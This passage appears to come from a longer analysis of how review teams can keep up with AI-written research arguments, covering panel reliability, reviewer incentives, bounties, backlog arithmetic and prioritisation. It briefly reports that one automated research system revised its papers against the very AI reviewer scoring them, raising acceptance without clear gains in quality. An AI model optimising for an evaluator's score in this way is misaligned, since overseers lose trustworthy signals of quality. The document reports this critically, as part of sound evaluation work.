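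After discussion, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores for an application grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points. This is roughly the increase expected if discussion had replaced three independent opinions with one shared opinion, because a single score varies about 1.7 (√3) times as much as the average of three independent scores. Part of the growth may come from how the applications were selected, though. The comparison includes only those that at least two panels had placed in their top half, which keeps the scores before discussion close together. It also covers only 12 applications, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

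In larger samples, meetings rarely change the outcome. Carpenter and colleagues compared scores before and after discussion in panels run by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, some face to face and some by telephone. According to the institute's summary, *New study improves understanding of best practices in peer-review of research proposals* (2015), the shifts were small in both settings, and discussion moved at least 10% of applications across the funding line. Longer discussions did not produce much larger shifts. Scores often got worse after the meeting, possibly because reviewers pointed out flaws that others had missed, but they could also have dropped because reviewers became more cautious.

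*Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, describes these panels as having 7 to 12 experts for each discussion. If they spent 15 minutes on a proposal, as Pier's panels did, each discussion took 1.75 to 3 reviewer-hours. If discussion changed 10% to 13% of decisions, as estimated earlier, each changed decision took roughly 13 to 30 reviewer-hours, or $2,000 to $4,500 at $150 an hour. Nobody knows how many of these changes improved the decision.

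In Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, Elizabeth Pier asked, "Would it be better for the reviewers not to meet?" Cancelling the meeting is not enough, because separate verdicts from a few people are also unreliable. In a later analysis, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) concluded that the result depended more on which reviewer got an application than on the research it proposed.

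The alternative is to collect more separate scores. The reliability of a single reviewer's score, *r*, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the grant applications themselves. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* independent reviewers' scores as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Hesselberg and colleagues cite values of *r* between 0.17 and 0.37 from earlier grant studies. Reaching 0.75, which researchers commonly call good reliability, would take 15 reviewers per application at the low end of that range and 6 at the high end.

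In *Influence of external peer reviewer scores for funding applications*, Sorrell, McArdle and colleagues (2018) found no detectable benefit from more than four reviewers, a much smaller number. But they measured how strongly the scores influenced a funding board's decision, and a board can ignore good information. Four reviewers are enough for an organiser who only needs a verdict that the board will accept, but an organiser who needs one that different reviewers would reproduce has to use more reviewers or make the task clearer. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help more than attempts to change how reviewers behave, though only incrementally.

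These results favour discussing objections but not scores. Reviewers can write down the flaws they see before they meet, discuss only whether each one is real, and then score separately. This still lets one reviewer point out something the others missed, but gives the chair much less opportunity to move three scores at once with a single remark. No panel study seems to have tested exactly this procedure.

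### What a second look leaves uncorrected

Emery Cooper's second look, described earlier, brought her ratings 37% closer to the group's final average. But in the Eiffel Tower experiment, people's second answers to the four questions their groups had not discussed reduced the error of the average by less than 3%.

The difference is probably that someone who guesses a height twice relies on the same memory both times, while a reviewer who returns to an argument can consult the text, the scoring rules and perhaps a note of what bothered them the first time. Any of these may contradict the first verdict.

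Hesselberg and colleagues borrow a classification of noise in judgment from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Occasion noise is the variation one person would show in judging the same case on different days. Level noise comes from some people being harsher than others in general, and pattern noise from a particular person's reaction to a particular kind of case. Rereading can reduce occasion noise but does little about a reviewer's lasting dislike of thought experiments. In the Norwegian grant data, general harshness and other stable tendencies accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. More than half remained after the model accounted for reviewers, applications and programmes. This remainder mixes pattern noise with occasion noise, so we cannot tell from it how much of the disagreement a second look would remove.

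A second look would also miss some errors because they affect nearly everyone in the same way. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one case, a disease threatened 800 people. A cautious programme would certainly save 200 of them, and a risky one had a one in four chance of saving everybody. Other participants read the same case with the outcomes described as deaths. People tend to choose the cautious programme when they read about lives saved and the risky one when they read about deaths.

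This affected philosophers as much as the comparison group. The order of the cases also influenced their judgments of trolley problems, in which someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle but one other person dies as a result. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce either effect. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on these issues, or among those who said they already had a stable opinion.

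Unstable reactions to cases matter to a reviewer because philosophers often use such reactions as premises. In an earlier experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases even influenced whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Someone who accepts a general principle because of the order of an argument's examples will probably overestimate the strength of the rest of the argument.

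Still, this is a weak test of slow reflection. Participants could take longer than the fifteen-second minimum, but returning to an argument the next day is quite different. They also had to react to a case rather than check whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and philosophical training may help more with that kind of checking.

A later test was slightly more favourable to experts. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each with two versions designed to pull judgements in opposite directions. Across all five, the wording influenced both groups, and the difference between the groups was too small to rule out chance. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. The question mentioned either the five saved or the one killed. This difference in wording clearly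 influenced the laypeople but had no significant effect on the philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann interpret this as a real advantage for experts in some cases. They also concede that nobody can tell in advance which cases, and that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for testing several scenarios.

Advice to imagine other wordings did not help the philosophers, so an organiser should supply one. One reviewer can read the argument as written while another reads a version with the examples in reverse order, or with outcomes described as deaths instead of lives saved. If their verdicts differ, at least part of the argument's force may come from its presentation. This adds one reading and a few minutes for a person to check the second version, which a language model can draft in seconds.

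### What money buys

Paying reviewers more may make them think for longer without making their judgments much better. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, including the Wason task. Some students earned nothing for a correct answer, some could earn a normal laboratory payment, and some could earn roughly a month's income. The largest rewards made the students spend about 40% longer on the problems, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

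Those students may have lacked an insight that no amount of effort would have given them. An expert reviewer who already knows what to look for may gain more from the extra time. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a reviewer who missed a flaw was careless, or would have caught it for a larger fee.

Maciejovsky and Budescu got more encouraging results with a different kind of incentive, replacing group discussion of the Wason task with auctions in which participants competed for money. People learned about as much as they did in cooperative groups, and applied what they had learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to pooled information and feedback about payoffs. Participants could see which answers made money, which is possible only when the experimenter knows the right answer.

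Trials at scientific journals have mostly found that paying reviewers makes them faster. In a trial with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014), offering $100 for a report within four weeks shortened the median review by about eight days compared with the same deadline without payment, and the quality of the reports hardly changed. In a more recent trial, *Critical Care Medicine* offered some reviewers $250. They were slightly more likely to accept the invitation than reviewers who were not offered money, and their reports arrived about a day sooner, with no clear change in quality.

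*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), a theoretical study of peer review, cites Chetty's trial and a laboratory experiment by Squazzoni and colleagues as evidence that reviewing responds to monetary and social incentives. But in the laboratory experiment, material rewards made reviewing worse, possibly because people who had acted from a sense of duty began to treat it as a transaction. For conceptual arguments, the safest use of a flat fee is therefore to recruit qualified people who would otherwise decline. An organiser should not expect the fee to make them review any better in a given hour.

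### Paying for flaws instead of verdicts

Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other can penalise the ones an organiser wants, who notice flaws that most others miss. Suppose a reviewer notices a flaw that only 30% of their colleagues would notice, and will earn $100 if their verdict matches a randomly chosen colleague's. The reviewer would earn $30 on average by reporting the flaw and $70 by calling the argument sound.

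The incentive changes if the colleague first reads an explanation of the flaw. If 80% of colleagues would then accept the flaw, reporting it earns $80 on average. An organiser can pay for a specific objection that other people confirm after seeing it, without knowing beforehand whether the argument was sound. This works for flaws that Laughlin would call demonstrable. But it gives reviewers no reason to look for weaknesses that remain a matter of opinion, and it pays nothing to someone who correctly concludes that an argument has no serious flaw. The organiser still needs a flat fee for both cases.

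The ERROR project at the University of Bern pays reviewers to check published scientific papers. A reviewer receives a fee of up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. The project planned to examine 100 papers over four years with a budget of 250,000 francs, or 2,500 francs per paper. This model suits errors in data and code because anyone can rerun the calculation. For a philosophical objection, someone would have to judge whether it is right, and paying that person would add to the cost.

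The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate social science papers. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes how The Unjournal's evaluators write a report, assess the paper's main claims, and rate qualities such as strength of evidence, giving a range to show their uncertainty. The Unjournal publishes every evaluation, including very critical ones, so a careless report can embarrass whoever signs it. By October 2025 it had published human evaluations of 59 papers.

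Its evaluators also predict how prestigious a journal the paper will appear in. An organiser can score and pay for these predictions once the outcome is known, but, as Reinstein and colleagues acknowledge, publication does not establish a paper's true quality. A review of alignment arguments could likewise pay for forecasts of the results of relevant experiments. If nobody will ever test an argument, the only event to forecast may be a later panel's verdict, and paying for those forecasts again rewards agreement.

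Another option is to plant known flaws. The organiser takes a few arguments that reviewers already regard as sound, has someone insert an error into each, and pays a bonus to every reviewer who finds one. Reviewers who know that some arguments contain planted errors have a reason to read all of them carefully. This method also measures the detection rate, the probability that a reviewer who reads an unsound argument notices that it is unsound. However, a planted error may be easier to find than one that the argument's author missed, so the measured rate is likely too high.

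### Bounties when reports are cheap to write

An open bounty pays anyone who finds a flaw, so it is attractive when the organiser doesn't know who has the relevant insight. It relies on the effort of writing a report to deter bad ones. Suppose a bounty pays *B*, writing a report takes effort worth *c*, and its author thinks it has probability *p* of succeeding. Submitting is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than *c*.

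With a $1,000 bounty, a person who needs three hours to write a careful objection, at $150 an hour, can expect to gain only if its chance of success is above 45%. Someone who can have a language model write an objection for a dollar can expect to gain even if its chance is only slightly above one in a thousand. The organiser's costs don't fall in the same way. If each report takes 20 minutes to judge and one in fifty is right, finding one real flaw takes almost 17 reviewer-hours, or $2,500 at the same rate on top of the bounty, which could have paid an expert to work only on the argument for two full days.

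An organiser also can't filter the reports by how well written they are. Achim cites evidence that more sophisticated writing used to go with a better chance of publication for scientific manuscripts, but goes with a worse chance among those written with the help of language models.

In Achim's model, researchers know how good their work is, but an editor can see only how ambitious it looks and has to decide how closely reviewers should examine it. Weak researchers have little reason to imitate strong ones as long as ambitious work is hard to produce. Once it gets easier, they can imitate them, and the editor has to demand ever more ambitious work to tell the two apart, which takes reviewers longer to check. Beyond some point, making production even easier no longer increases the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it. Reviewers in the model also volunteer less time as they expect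 to contribute less by reviewing, which adds to the loss.

Achim's remedies include a submission fee that depends on how ambitious the work is. In a simplified version of the model with two kinds of researcher, such fees can fully restore the allocation that an editor with perfect information would choose, if production costs are low enough. A bounty can use a refundable deposit in the same way. If authors lose a $50 deposit when their report fails, the dollar report from the example is worth submitting only if its chance of success is above about 5%. The lost deposit also pays for the 20 minutes someone spent on the failed report.

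A deposit discourages reviewers who have a correct but subtle objection and doubt that the adjudicator will follow it, yet bounties are most useful for finding such objections. It also relies on reviewers being able to estimate their chances. Someone who forwards whatever a model wrote may have no idea, though the risk of losing $50 per report gives them a reason to check. The simplest protection is to invite a few reviewers, as the ERROR project does, and offer the bonus only to them. The organiser then gives up the chance that a stranger has the missing insight, but knows in advance how many reports to expect.

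### Matching the aid to the suspected flaw

The table below gives costs for an argument of a few hundred words, calculated from the times and prices above. These costs are in addition to a first reading by one person, except where the table gives a number of reviewers or groups. An argument is decisive if a later decision or a large body of further work depends on it.

| Suspected flaw | Aid | Likely cost |
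|---|---|---|
| A misread premise, a skipped step or a score given in haste | A second look by the same reviewer | 5 to 15 minutes |
| An ambiguity, a counterexample or an earlier paper that another reviewer may know about | Written objections, then a discussion of whether they are real | 15 to 50 reviewer-minutes |
| A premise that some people find plausible and others don't | Separate scores without a meeting, with the spread reported alongside the average | 30 minutes to almost 4 hours for 6 to 15 reviewers |
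| A conclusion that owes its appeal to wording or to the order of examples | Two reviewers who read different versions | 10 to 30 minutes, plus a few minutes to check the second version |
| A blind spot that one group may share, in a decisive argument | Two groups that discuss it separately | 2.5 to 4.5 reviewer-hours |
| A deep flaw in a decisive argument that may take a day to find | An invited expert, with a fee for the day and a bonus for a confirmed flaw | About $1,200, plus the bonus and an adjudicator's time |

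## Comparing reviewer hours with AI output

To find out whether a review team can keep up, an organiser needs to know how many items the AI systems produce per week (*P*), how many reviewer-hours one item takes (*h*), and how many reviewer-hours the team has each week (*H*). The team can review *H* / *h* items a week. Its coverage, the share of the arguments produced that receive deliberative review, is

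*H* / (*h* × *P*),

up to a maximum of 100%. If the team can't review everything, the backlog grows by *P* − *H* / *h* items every week.

### Ten reviewers and a thousand arguments

Suppose ten reviewers each give ten hours a week, so *H* is 100. In TASTE, one short proposal took 40 minutes of reviewer time. At that rate, the ten reviewers can deliberate on 150 items a week. If each item is a full paper that takes three eight-hour days, they can review about four a week. If AI agents write 1,000 short arguments a week, coverage is 15% and the backlog grows by 850 a week.

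After a year, 44,200 arguments would be waiting for review. Even if the agents stopped writing then, the team would need more than five and a half years to review them. If reviewers take the arguments in order of arrival, one written as early as the end of week ten would wait over a year.

A growing backlog does little harm if nobody needs the old arguments. Many alignment arguments concern a particular model or training method and stop being useful once a developer replaces it. An organiser who can discard such arguments needs to track only coverage. If later work builds on the unread arguments, the backlog matters too.

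The table shows what a larger team or a faster review would achieve.

| Situation | Arguments reviewed per week | Coverage | Weekly growth of the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, 40 minutes per argument | 150 | 15% | 850 |
| Twenty reviewers, 40 minutes | 300 | 30% | 700 |
| Ten reviewers, 20 minutes | 300 | 30% | 700 |
| Twenty reviewers, 20 minutes | 600 | 60% | 400 |
| Twenty reviewers, 20 minutes, and the agents write 2,000 arguments | 600 | 30% | 1,400 |

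Doubling the number of reviewers or halving the time per argument still leaves 70% of the arguments unread. Reading everything at 40 minutes per argument would take 67 reviewers. Ten reviewers could read everything only if each argument got a single six-minute reading from one person. In the last row, the team reviews four times as many arguments as it did at the start, but its backlog grows faster because the agents have doubled their output.

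Spending less time on each argument costs less than hiring more reviewers, and some time savings may do little harm to the reviews. If reviewers skipped the discussion, which did not improve overall agreement in TASTE, each argument would take 24 minutes and the team could review 250 a week.

A faster review may miss more unsound arguments. Suppose a fifth of the arguments are unsound, and reviewers catch 60% of those when they spend 40 minutes on each argument but only 40% when they spend 20. If they work 100 hours a week and never reject a sound argument, the faster review finds 24 unsound arguments a week instead of 18, because it covers twice as many arguments. But 13% of the arguments it approves are unsound, compared with 9% for the slower review. The faster review therefore suits someone who wants to remove as many bad arguments as possible, while the slower one suits someone who has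 to rely on the arguments that pass.

A team reviewing long papers also needs some spare capacity. In the simplest queueing model, where papers arrive at random and review times vary at random, a team that is busy 95% of the time has an average of 19 papers waiting or under review. If its ten reviewers together finish four papers a week, the average delay is nearly five weeks, even though they can keep up on average. If the team is busy only 80% of the time, the average falls to four papers and the delay to a little more than a week.

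### Months of review from a few weeks of AI work

The best-documented case so far is an experiment that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran at Purdue University and describe in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). They gave groups of AI agents a short description of a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and to software, and an instruction to make real progress and not stop. The topics ranged in breadth from a family of quantum algorithms for sparse optimisation problems to mixed-integer nonlinear programming, the study of optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers.

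The agents chose which problems to work on. Gusev and Bernal Neira supplied no scientific ideas and corrected no results, but they decided when to ask for papers and which of the agents' topics to write up. They required an agent with no memory of the work to review every result. They also asked the agents to prove results in Lean, a proof assistant, where the agents judged it worthwhile.

Everything ran on one machine, mostly with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers paid $800 a month for four $200 subscriptions. They estimate that the same usage at pay-per-use prices would have cost more than $15,000 in the first four weeks. The agents spent most of the time waiting for usage caps to reset.

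Within a few weeks, the agents produced 45 potential papers in five theoretical fields and proposals for eight experimental programmes in catalysis. Twenty-two of the papers are complete drafts, nine share one long summary document, and 14 exist only as notes. On the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the researchers could read in a week.

Gusev and Bernal Neira have reviewed only part of this output. They estimate that a full review would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months of full-time work. This assumes three working days for each of the 53 items, a figure they did not measure and consider "more likely too low". The page counts also suggest that three days is too low, because the drafts and summary documents for 35 of the items total 1,699 pages. A reviewer who spent three days on each of those items would have to check about 16 pages of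 new technical work a day.

At $150 an hour, the review would cost about $190,000. That is almost 13 times the metered estimate for producing the work and nearly 240 times the price of a month's subscriptions. If production took four weeks, the agents completed about 13 items a week. The two researchers could review just over three a week if they did nothing else, which is 25% coverage. Because the caps limited production, more subscriptions would have lowered coverage further. A group that runs its own agents can deliberately cap their output at what its reviewers can read.

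The comparison would mean less if a reviewer could dismiss most of the drafts at a glance. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect the drafts to do about as well as a batch of human submissions, and have found no major scientific error in what they have checked. They acknowledge that this doesn't show how much of the rest is sound, and they don't know how many of the 45 potential papers are distinct, new and useful.

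All of these fields are theoretical science or engineering, where machines can do part of the checking. Some of the main results have Lean proofs, and some of the numerical results come with certificates that a separate program can verify. Gusev and Bernal Neira distinguish three levels of trust, the first of which consists of mechanical checks like these.

People still have to check whether the statements proved in Lean match the claims in the drafts, which the researchers have not yet done. In another case, the agents reported certified lower bounds for 269 of 289 standard optimisation problems. Other agents then audited the results and found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs and a new run, the number fell to 203. No bound turned out to be false, but some of the justifications were invalid.

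Mechanical checks reduce *h*. If they cut a 24-hour review in half, ten reviewers can handle eight papers a week instead of four. These checks save almost no time on a philosophical argument, so a philosophy paper that raised as many difficulties as one of these drafts would take reviewers longer.

The three-day figure may still be too high for philosophy. Many philosophy papers are shorter than these drafts, and a reader may find a fatal objection within an hour. At one working day per paper, ten reviewers could review about 12 a week. Nobody has measured how long a careful review of an AI-written philosophy paper takes, so an organiser should time a few before setting a schedule.

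### The papers that only AI reviewers scored

When AI produces work faster than people can review it, developers may have AI reviewers score all of it and people read part of it. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did this in *ScientistTwo* with an automated research system from Google. They gave it 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. For each problem, the system looked for weaknesses in the published method, tested new ideas in experiments, and wrote a paper if it found an improvement, which it did for 86 of them.

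Nine experienced reviewers read 33 of the 86 papers (38%). All 33 were based on problems from the NeurIPS conference. The reviewers gave them an average of 3.7 out of 5 for overall maturity and readiness for a leading conference, and rated them equal to human-written papers in direct comparisons. These ratings are good evidence about the 33 papers, but the panel did not read the other 53, most of which were based on problems from a different conference.

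AI reviewers scored all 86 papers. One of them, ScholarPeer, would have accepted 92%, but the system had used ScholarPeer's comments to revise its papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had no part in producing the papers, would have accepted 72%. In a test on 49 papers, a second round of revision raised ScholarPeer's acceptance rate from 80% to 94%, while the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer papers than before. The later revisions may therefore have fitted the papers to ScholarPeer's criteria without making them better.

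Results from other systems also suggest that AI scores are a poor substitute for human reading. *FARS* (2026) describes another automated research system, whose papers averaged 5.00 from the same Stanford reviewer but only 3.23 from an expert panel. In *MLReplicate* (2026), AI reviewers accepted ten of 37 AI-written papers. Human reviewers then read only those ten and were much more critical. Since no human reviewer read the 27 rejected papers, the test could not show whether the AI reviewers had rejected any good ones.

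On the NeurIPS problems, ScientistTwo needed about two and a half days and $3,765 per paper. A three-day human review at $150 an hour costs $3,600, so checking a paper would cost almost as much as producing it. One copy of the system running continuously could attempt nearly three papers a week. Even though the system fails on a fifth of problems, ten part-time reviewers could keep up with one copy but not two.

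Much of ScientistTwo's cost came from experiments, which a purely conceptual argument doesn't need. Producing a philosophy paper with AI therefore probably costs closer to what the Purdue drafts did, which was less than $300 per item even at the metered estimate.

### Submissions to journals and conferences

Submissions are rising across academic publishing. Achim's figures from the largest publishers show that submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and submissions to Springer Nature rose by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. The preprint server arXiv received 284,486 papers in 2025, 14% more than the year before. For comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by about 4% to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

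Submission growth has continued to accelerate in 2026. According to Josh Dahl, who manages the submission system ScholarOne, journals using it received 33% more submissions in the first quarter than a year earlier, after a 17% rise the year before. Submissions rose 81% at the smallest journals and 20% at the largest. Dahl points out that this pattern is consistent with careless AI-assisted papers going to the journals least able to filter them, but also with legitimate growth in new research communities.

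Submissions to computer science conferences have grown faster still. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS received 75% more submissions in 2025 than in 2023. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, reports that a recent submission cycle for the ACL conferences on language technology brought in more than 17,000 papers, up from about 10,000 in the previous cycle. Submissions to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* have tripled, from 500 every 60 days to 500 every 19 days, and the journal has announced a quota for each author.

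These figures include both human-written and AI-written work, and not all of the growth comes from AI. The pressure on reviewers is modest compared with the example of a thousand arguments a week. At 33% a year, submissions take almost two and a half years to double, which gives a journal some time to recruit reviewers, whereas a group running agents can double its output in a day.

Editors have protected reviewers by rejecting more papers without sending them out for review. Dahl reports that these desk rejections grew by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions on submissions grew by 43%. Editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. These figures imply that acceptances rose by only about 17%.

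### How one journal kept up

Gartenberg and colleagues studied this pressure at the management journal *Organization Science*, which had asked them to examine the effects of AI. They analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026, using a detection program called Pangram to estimate how much of each text AI had written. For submissions, they mainly tested the abstracts, because a sample of 230 manuscripts had shown that the abstract was a reasonable guide to the rest.

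Submissions were 42% higher in the equivalent period two years later than from January 2022 to November 2023. The earlier period includes a year when ChatGPT was available, so the full effect could be larger. Submissions with little or no AI writing fell, so those with more AI writing accounted for the whole increase.

The table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. An invitation to revise a paper is the usual route to publication.

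| Estimated AI writing in the abstract | Submissions | Desk rejections | Invitations to revise | Submissions per invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 329 | 8 |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 39% | 101 | 8 |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 57% | 40 | 18 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 15 | 32 |

Editors screened 32 of the papers with the most AI writing for every one worth revising, compared with eight of those with the least. Of the 473 papers with the most AI writing, 144 still went out to reviewers. A filter that rejects 70% of weak submissions saves reviewers much of the work, but editors must still look at all of them.

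When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer statistically significant, so the link doesn't show that using AI makes a given paper worse. Authors with weaker papers may use AI more. The cause matters less to someone planning a review, because either way the journal received more papers and a smaller share were worth a reviewer's time.

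*Organization Science* coped by increasing the number of deputy editors, who do most of the first screening, from six to eleven, and senior editors from about 30 to 60. The number of papers per deputy editor and per reviewer stayed about the same, and senior editors had fewer papers each. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 papers a year, or about five a week. The journal raised *H* enough to match a 42% rise in *P*. As a leading journal, it could attract the volunteers this required, which a small research group probably couldn't do.

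Some reviewing time may also be less valuable than before. More than 30% of the journal's reviews now contain some AI writing. Reviews with more AI writing were harder to read, and focused more on theory and less on data than other reviews of the same papers. Gartenberg and colleagues found no sign that these reviews changed editors' decisions, possibly because the editors ignored them and relied on their own judgement. If so, editors had to spend their own time replacing those reviews.

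### More reviewers, fewer acceptances

Editors now find it much harder to get someone to agree to a review. Achim cites data from a large submission system showing that reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, reports that editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to secure one review. For every 100 invitations, they wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never reply. That is about 18 days for each review they secure, though some waits overlap when editors invite several people at once.

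The fall in the acceptance rate makes the shortage look worse than it is. Over the same years, the number of invitations more than doubled while the acceptance rate fell by about half, so the total number of accepted reviews probably did not fall. Silverchair also reports that the pool of reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025. If these figures are comparable, the average reviewer accepted up to a third fewer reviews.

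An organiser should therefore estimate *H* from the hours reviewers have worked, not from the number of people on a list or the share who accept invitations. A list can grow by half without adding any reviewing time. Hours worked are the right measure whether people decline because they are tired or because, as in Achim's economic model, they expect to contribute less by reviewing.

AI could also increase *H* by freeing researchers from other work. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking AI output. If AI saved each of the ten reviewers eight hours a week, and each spent a quarter of that time on the shared review, the team would gain 20 hours. It could then review 180 arguments a week instead of 150, raising coverage from 15% to 18%.

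### Philosophy and alignment have few counts

Philosophy journals were busy before AI-written papers became a common worry. One leading journal received 403 submissions in the first half of 2025, or between 15 and 16 a week, according to Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. The ten reviewers in the example could review 27% of these papers at three working days each, or 81% at one day each. Submissions to this one journal would therefore exceed the team's capacity even if none were written by AI.

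Nobody seems to know how much AI-written work journals receive. A summary on Daily Nous says they are receiving it, "but it isn't clear how much". The most specific report is in Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals*, where Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, mentions a "double-digit number" of submissions with strong evidence of machine-generated content. Those papers made little sense and often gave false university affiliations, so they were probably much quicker to reject than a competent argument with a hidden flaw.

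Editors in nearby fields report larger increases. Meijer and Webster (2026) write in *An Explosion of Submissions* that submissions to *Information Polity*, a journal about government and information technology, have more than doubled since 2023. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* reports that journal editors in applied linguistics and writing studies have spoken of submissions doubling or tripling within a year, but these figures come from conference remarks, not published counts.

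A backlog alone doesn't show that AI caused it. The ethics journal *Utilitas* paused submissions in 2026 to deal with a backlog, but Daily Nous' *Utilitas Pausing Submissions, Bringing on More Editors* quotes an announcement that attributes the delays to a change of editorial teams. A small journal can fall behind because *H* drops for a few months while *P* stays the same.

Authors' incentives are a good reason to expect AI submissions in philosophy to grow. *Time for Slow Philosophy*, a blog post by a philosophy professor, applies the *Organization Science* results to an author's choices. Papers with the most AI writing received an invitation to revise 3.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% for those with the least. An author who can write four papers with AI in the time one would otherwise take can therefore expect slightly more invitations, but the journal has to process four papers instead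 of one. The post supports a proposal by the philosopher Jennifer Whiting to judge candidates for promotion only by their best few publications, which would remove much of the reward for writing more.

We found no count of the AI-written arguments posted to PhilArchive, an open archive for philosophy papers, or to the forums where alignment researchers publish. A group that runs its own agents can count their output. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, produced 1,601 training methods. If agents wrote that many short arguments, deliberating on each for 40 minutes would take 1,067 reviewer-hours, or nearly 11 weeks for the team of ten.

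## Choosing which arguments people read first

If a team can review only 15% of the arguments it receives, it is better to estimate how much harm an hour of review is likely to prevent for each one and start with the highest estimates. Reviewing in order of arrival gives a remark that nobody will use as much attention as a definition that a year of experiments depends on.

### The value of a reviewer-hour

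Suppose people will use an argument unless a reviewer finds a flaw in it. Reviewing it prevents a loss only if the argument is unsound and the reviewer notices. The expected value of each reviewer-hour is then

*u* × *d* × *L* / *h*,

where *u* is the probability that the argument is unsound, *d* is the detection rate, *L* is the loss that finding the flaw would avoid, and *h* is the number of hours the review takes. Any unit will do for *L* if it is the same for every argument. Hours of wasted work are convenient, because the result then shows how many hours of later work one reviewer-hour saves.

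Suppose a paper defines deception for 40 planned experiments, each of which will take a researcher 25 hours. If a wrong definition would make all of them useless, *L* is 1,000 hours. The team thinks the paper has a 10% chance of being unsound, and that a 24-hour review would catch half of all flaws. Each reviewer-hour then saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 / 24, or about 2.1 hours. A short argument might be 40% likely to be unsound but would waste only two hours if it were wrong. With the same detection rate and a 40-minute review, each reviewer-hour saves 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 / 0.67, or about 0.6 hours.

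The paper comes first, although it is a quarter as likely to be wrong as the short argument and takes 36 times as long to review. Reviewing four such papers would fill most of the week for the ten reviewers in the earlier example and save about 200 hours of work. Spending the week on 150 of the short arguments would save 60 hours. Reviewing the short argument at this depth takes more time than it saves, so it isn't worth doing even when the queue is empty.

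All of these inputs are guesses, and the order can change with any of them.

| Changed guess | Paper | Short argument |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| The paper has a 2% chance of being unsound | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Reviewers catch only 10% of flaws in the paper | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Thirty of the 40 experiments would be useful under any definition | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ten people rely on the short argument instead of one | 2.1 | 6.0 |

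Smaller mistakes can together have the same effect. If the guesses for *u*, *d* and *L* are each 50% too high for the paper, correcting them almost eliminates its lead. *L* can range from two hours to thousands of hours, while *u* and *d* seldom differ between arguments by more than a factor of ten. An organiser should therefore spend most of the estimating time on *L*. An estimate to the nearest power of ten is often enough to settle the order.

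Some hours spent on an argument are also more productive than others. Suppose the first four hours with the paper would catch a quarter of all flaws, and the other 20 hours another quarter. Each of the first four hours then saves 6.25 hours. If the reviewer finds nothing in that time, each remaining hour saves about 1.3. A team with several such papers should spend four hours on each before finishing any. Achim, whose economic model of peer review came up earlier, derives the same principle for an editor who can see how good each paper is. The editor should divide the reviewers' time so that the last hour spent on each paper establishes the same amount of knowledge.

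The formula leaves out the sound arguments that reviewers reject. If reviewers reject 5% of sound papers, and rejecting the definition of deception would mean losing 500 hours of value, reviewing that paper loses 0.9 × 0.05 × 500 = 22.5 hours of value on average. That lowers the saving from 2.1 to 1.1 hours per reviewer-hour.

The formula is right only for arguments that people would use even without a review. If a team discards whatever it hasn't read, as a journal does, a review is valuable when it confirms a sound argument. The organiser should then multiply the chance that the argument is sound by the chance that reviewers will accept it and by the gain from using it. This ranks arguments that are probably flawed lower, whereas the original formula ranks them higher. A research group whose agents build on each other's notes needs the original formula, because the agents use notes that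 nobody has reviewed.

### Tracing what depends on an argument

An organiser can estimate *L* by working backwards from a decision. If the decision is to deploy a model, the team lists the claims that would change that decision if they were false, then the arguments for each claim, and then the arguments and assumptions those rely on. An argument is decisive if removing it would leave one of the claims without support.

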